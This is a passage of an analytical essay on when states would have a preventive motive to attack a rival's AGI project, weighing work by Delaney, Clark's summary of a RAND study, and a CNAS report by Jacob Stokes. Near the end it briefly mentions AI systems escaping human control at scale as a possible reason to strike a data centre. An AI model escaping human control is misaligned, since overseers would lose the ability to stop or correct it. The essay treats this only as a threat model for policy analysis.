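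The result changes if Russia's position is already weak or if it is safe. If Russia's chance today were only 10%, it would be below the minimum at which any decline gives a side a reason to attack. If nuclear weapons would keep its chance at 30% whatever happened in AI, it would be hopelessly behind in AI but not a declining power. So Delaney's conclusion holds if Russian leaders believe that they still have a strong position and that American AI threatens it.

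A comparison of only Russia and the United States leaves out China. An attack that delayed American AI by a year might let China become dominant first. Russia would gain from that only if it feared a dominant United States more than a dominant China, or expected the delay to give everyone time to agree on limits.

A country's ability to attack is separate from its motive. Sabotage takes fewer resources than a war, and Delaney's examples include hiring criminals in the United States to cut fibre-optic cables or damage connections to the electricity grid. A country with poor AI could do these things. That makes an attack by Russia more feasible, but an attack would be just as feasible for a country with no preventive motive.

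### Does a side attack because it is ahead?

In his newsletter, Clark summarised the RAND study of preventive attack by saying that a country is more likely to attack others to stop them reaching AGI "if you're in the lead and you believe the technology is immensely powerful". But according to the passage he quotes from the study, a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it "vulnerable to predation by a hostile rival", and thinks force is a cost-effective way to "forestall its relative decline". A state does not have to be ahead to meet that condition.

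Clark's own explanation doesn't require it either. A few lines later he reasons that if AI spreads slowly, countries may feel they "have time to catch up" and are not being locked into a permanent disadvantage, which are concerns of a country that is behind. He also defines a preventive attack as one meant either to preserve an advantage or to keep a rival from gaining the upper hand, which covers both sides. The phrase about being in the lead is narrower than the rest of his summary and may just be loose wording in a short newsletter item.

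A better version would be that a country is more likely to attack a rival's AGI project if it believes the technology is immensely powerful and expects to be much weaker for a long time if the rival succeeds. Clark's version covers the case where the country is ahead but expects to be overtaken. That case is important because RAND judged attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than attacks to prevent one.

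Clark's conclusion might also hold because the state ahead in AI is more able to attack. He also quotes the study's claim that leaders might gamble on an attack if they think force can prevent the outcome they fear without escalating to a general war. The leading state might find this easier to believe if AI gives it better cyber weapons or stronger defences. That would make it more able to act on a preventive motive without giving it that motive.

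The opposite mistake is to think that only the laggard has a reason to attack. Delaney does not claim this, but his analysis could give that impression because it assumes, for simplicity, that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He says the same logic would apply if the countries switched places, but the laggard would still be the attacker.

This is a reasonable way to examine one danger, and the conclusion that a laggard might attack does not depend on what the leader does. But it does not follow that the leader has no reason to attack. If China could catch up a year or two after the United States reached AGI, that prospect would reassure China but worry the United States.

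The claim that "the leader has no reason to attack" is therefore true, as far as preventive motives go, of a leader that expects its advantage to last or grow. Such a leader is stable or rising, so it can wait. It might still attack for other reasons, for example if it wanted to take something and expected to win easily.

### Would an American strike on Chinese AGI be preventive?

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former national security official under President Obama, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how AGI could affect US-China relations. It recommends an exercise in which officials would explore "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes wanted them to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force. At an online event in early September, he added that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should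 work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

Newspapers emphasized the most dramatic option, military strikes, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, applied Stokes's phrase "laggard state" to the United States and quoted him as saying that such a state might "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems".

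The best American models are months ahead of China's, but Stokes worries that a surprise breakthrough could make the United States the laggard, and he cites Chinese progress in fields such as robotics. His report distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one alone has it, and both have it. If China were on the cusp, the United States might still be ahead by most measures and yet expect to be overtaken. If China alone had AGI, the United States would be the laggard, but it would have a preventive reason to attack only if it expected to fall further behind, for instance because China had not yet turned AGI into military strength.

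Getting AGI second would mean a decline in American power only if a Chinese AGI left the United States much weaker, and for long enough to matter. CNAS argues that AGI would "not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would have to put it to valuable uses at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail to. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal China's AGI. If that worked quickly, American decline would be brief, and the United States would have much less to gain from a strike.

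Stokes's report also covers AI systems that escape human control on a large scale. Only the danger to everyone could justify a strike on a Chinese data centre to stop such a system. The strike would not be preventive in this theory's sense, because the United States could have the same reason to shut down its own system.

Much of the public argument was about whether data centres could be attacked and what the consequences would be. Wilkins quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. There is little doubt about the first point, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war with the United States and was not attacking a nuclear power. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight,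 warned that strikes on China could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries. He also called it reckless to bomb data centres over how China might or might not use them in future.

Hartung's second objection concerns the expectation behind the attack. American officials would have to judge how close China was to AGI, what AGI would do for it and how long the advantage would last. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge at no distinct or observable moment, and recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Better tracking would help officials judge how close China was, but would help much less with the other two judgements.

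There is still a case for an exercise, because a government can study an option before deciding whether it would ever be worth using, and officials could use the exercise to examine the missing premise. The case for an actual strike is far weaker. It would require a large and lasting expected decline, an attack likely to prevent that decline, and good reason to think that the war Hartung fears would not follow.
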